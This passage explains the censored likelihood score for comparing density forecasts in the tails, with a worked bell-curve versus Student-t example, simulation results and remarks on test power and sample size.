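Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011), in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails*, repair this by scoring the ordinary days as well, but only on the question of whether the outcome fell in the tail. Let Q be the total probability that the forecast gave to the tail. The censored likelihood score is

- ln q(y) if the outcome y is in the tail
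- ln (1 − Q) if it is not

This is the log score the forecaster would get if the organiser recorded the exact return on crash days and wrote "no crash" on all the others. The proof that the log score is proper still applies, with "no crash" as one more possible outcome. How the forecast spreads its probability outside the tail no longer affects the score, but exaggerating the chance of a crash lowers the score on every day without one.

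Suppose again that the bell curve is true and the tail starts three standard deviations below the centre. The bell curve gives the tail a probability of 0.135%, and the Student-t gives it 0.586%. On each ordinary day, the bell curve leads by ln(0.99865/0.99414) = 0.0045 nats. On the one day in about 740 when the return falls in the tail, the Student-t leads by an average of 1.07 nats. Over 740 days, the bell curve gains about 3.3 nats and loses about 1.1, so the true forecast scores higher. The score that counted only the crash days would have included only the loss and favoured the Student-t.

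In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the censored likelihood also restores the correct ranking of the forecasters, with scores of −0.164 for the perfect forecaster, −0.204 for the forecaster with no signal and −2.205 for the extremist.

*Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) describes the score as the sum of two log scores, one for the yes-or-no forecast of whether the outcome will cross the threshold and one for the density of the outcome given that it has crossed, q(y)/Q. Diks and colleagues also proposed a conditional likelihood score, which keeps only the second part. It is proper, but it gives the same score to two forecasters who agree about how large crashes are, even if one expects a crash every year and the other expects one every century. In simulations by Diks and colleagues, the censored version performed better in every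 case.

Censoring throws away information about ordinary outcomes, so it doesn't necessarily make a comparison more powerful. Lerch and colleagues repeated an experiment in which the truth is a bell curve and the rival is the Student-t with five degrees of freedom. They chose each sample size so that the tail would contain five outcomes on average. Tests using the ordinary log score were competitive with tests using the censored likelihood or other tail-weighted scores. They also ran one-sided tests for the Student-t against the bell curve. When the Student-t was the true density and the tail was far from the centre, tests using the ordinary log score detected it much more often than tests using the tail-weighted scores. One possible reason is that the two densities also differ in the middle, where there is far more data.

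Some users need a good description of large losses and don't mind if the rest of the density is wrong. For that problem, *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) shows that the difference in censored likelihood gives an optimal test. They should choose the threshold for a large loss before seeing the outcomes and expect to wait a long time for an answer. If returns follow a bell curve, collecting five that are more than three standard deviations below the centre takes about 3,700 trading days, or nearly fifteen years.
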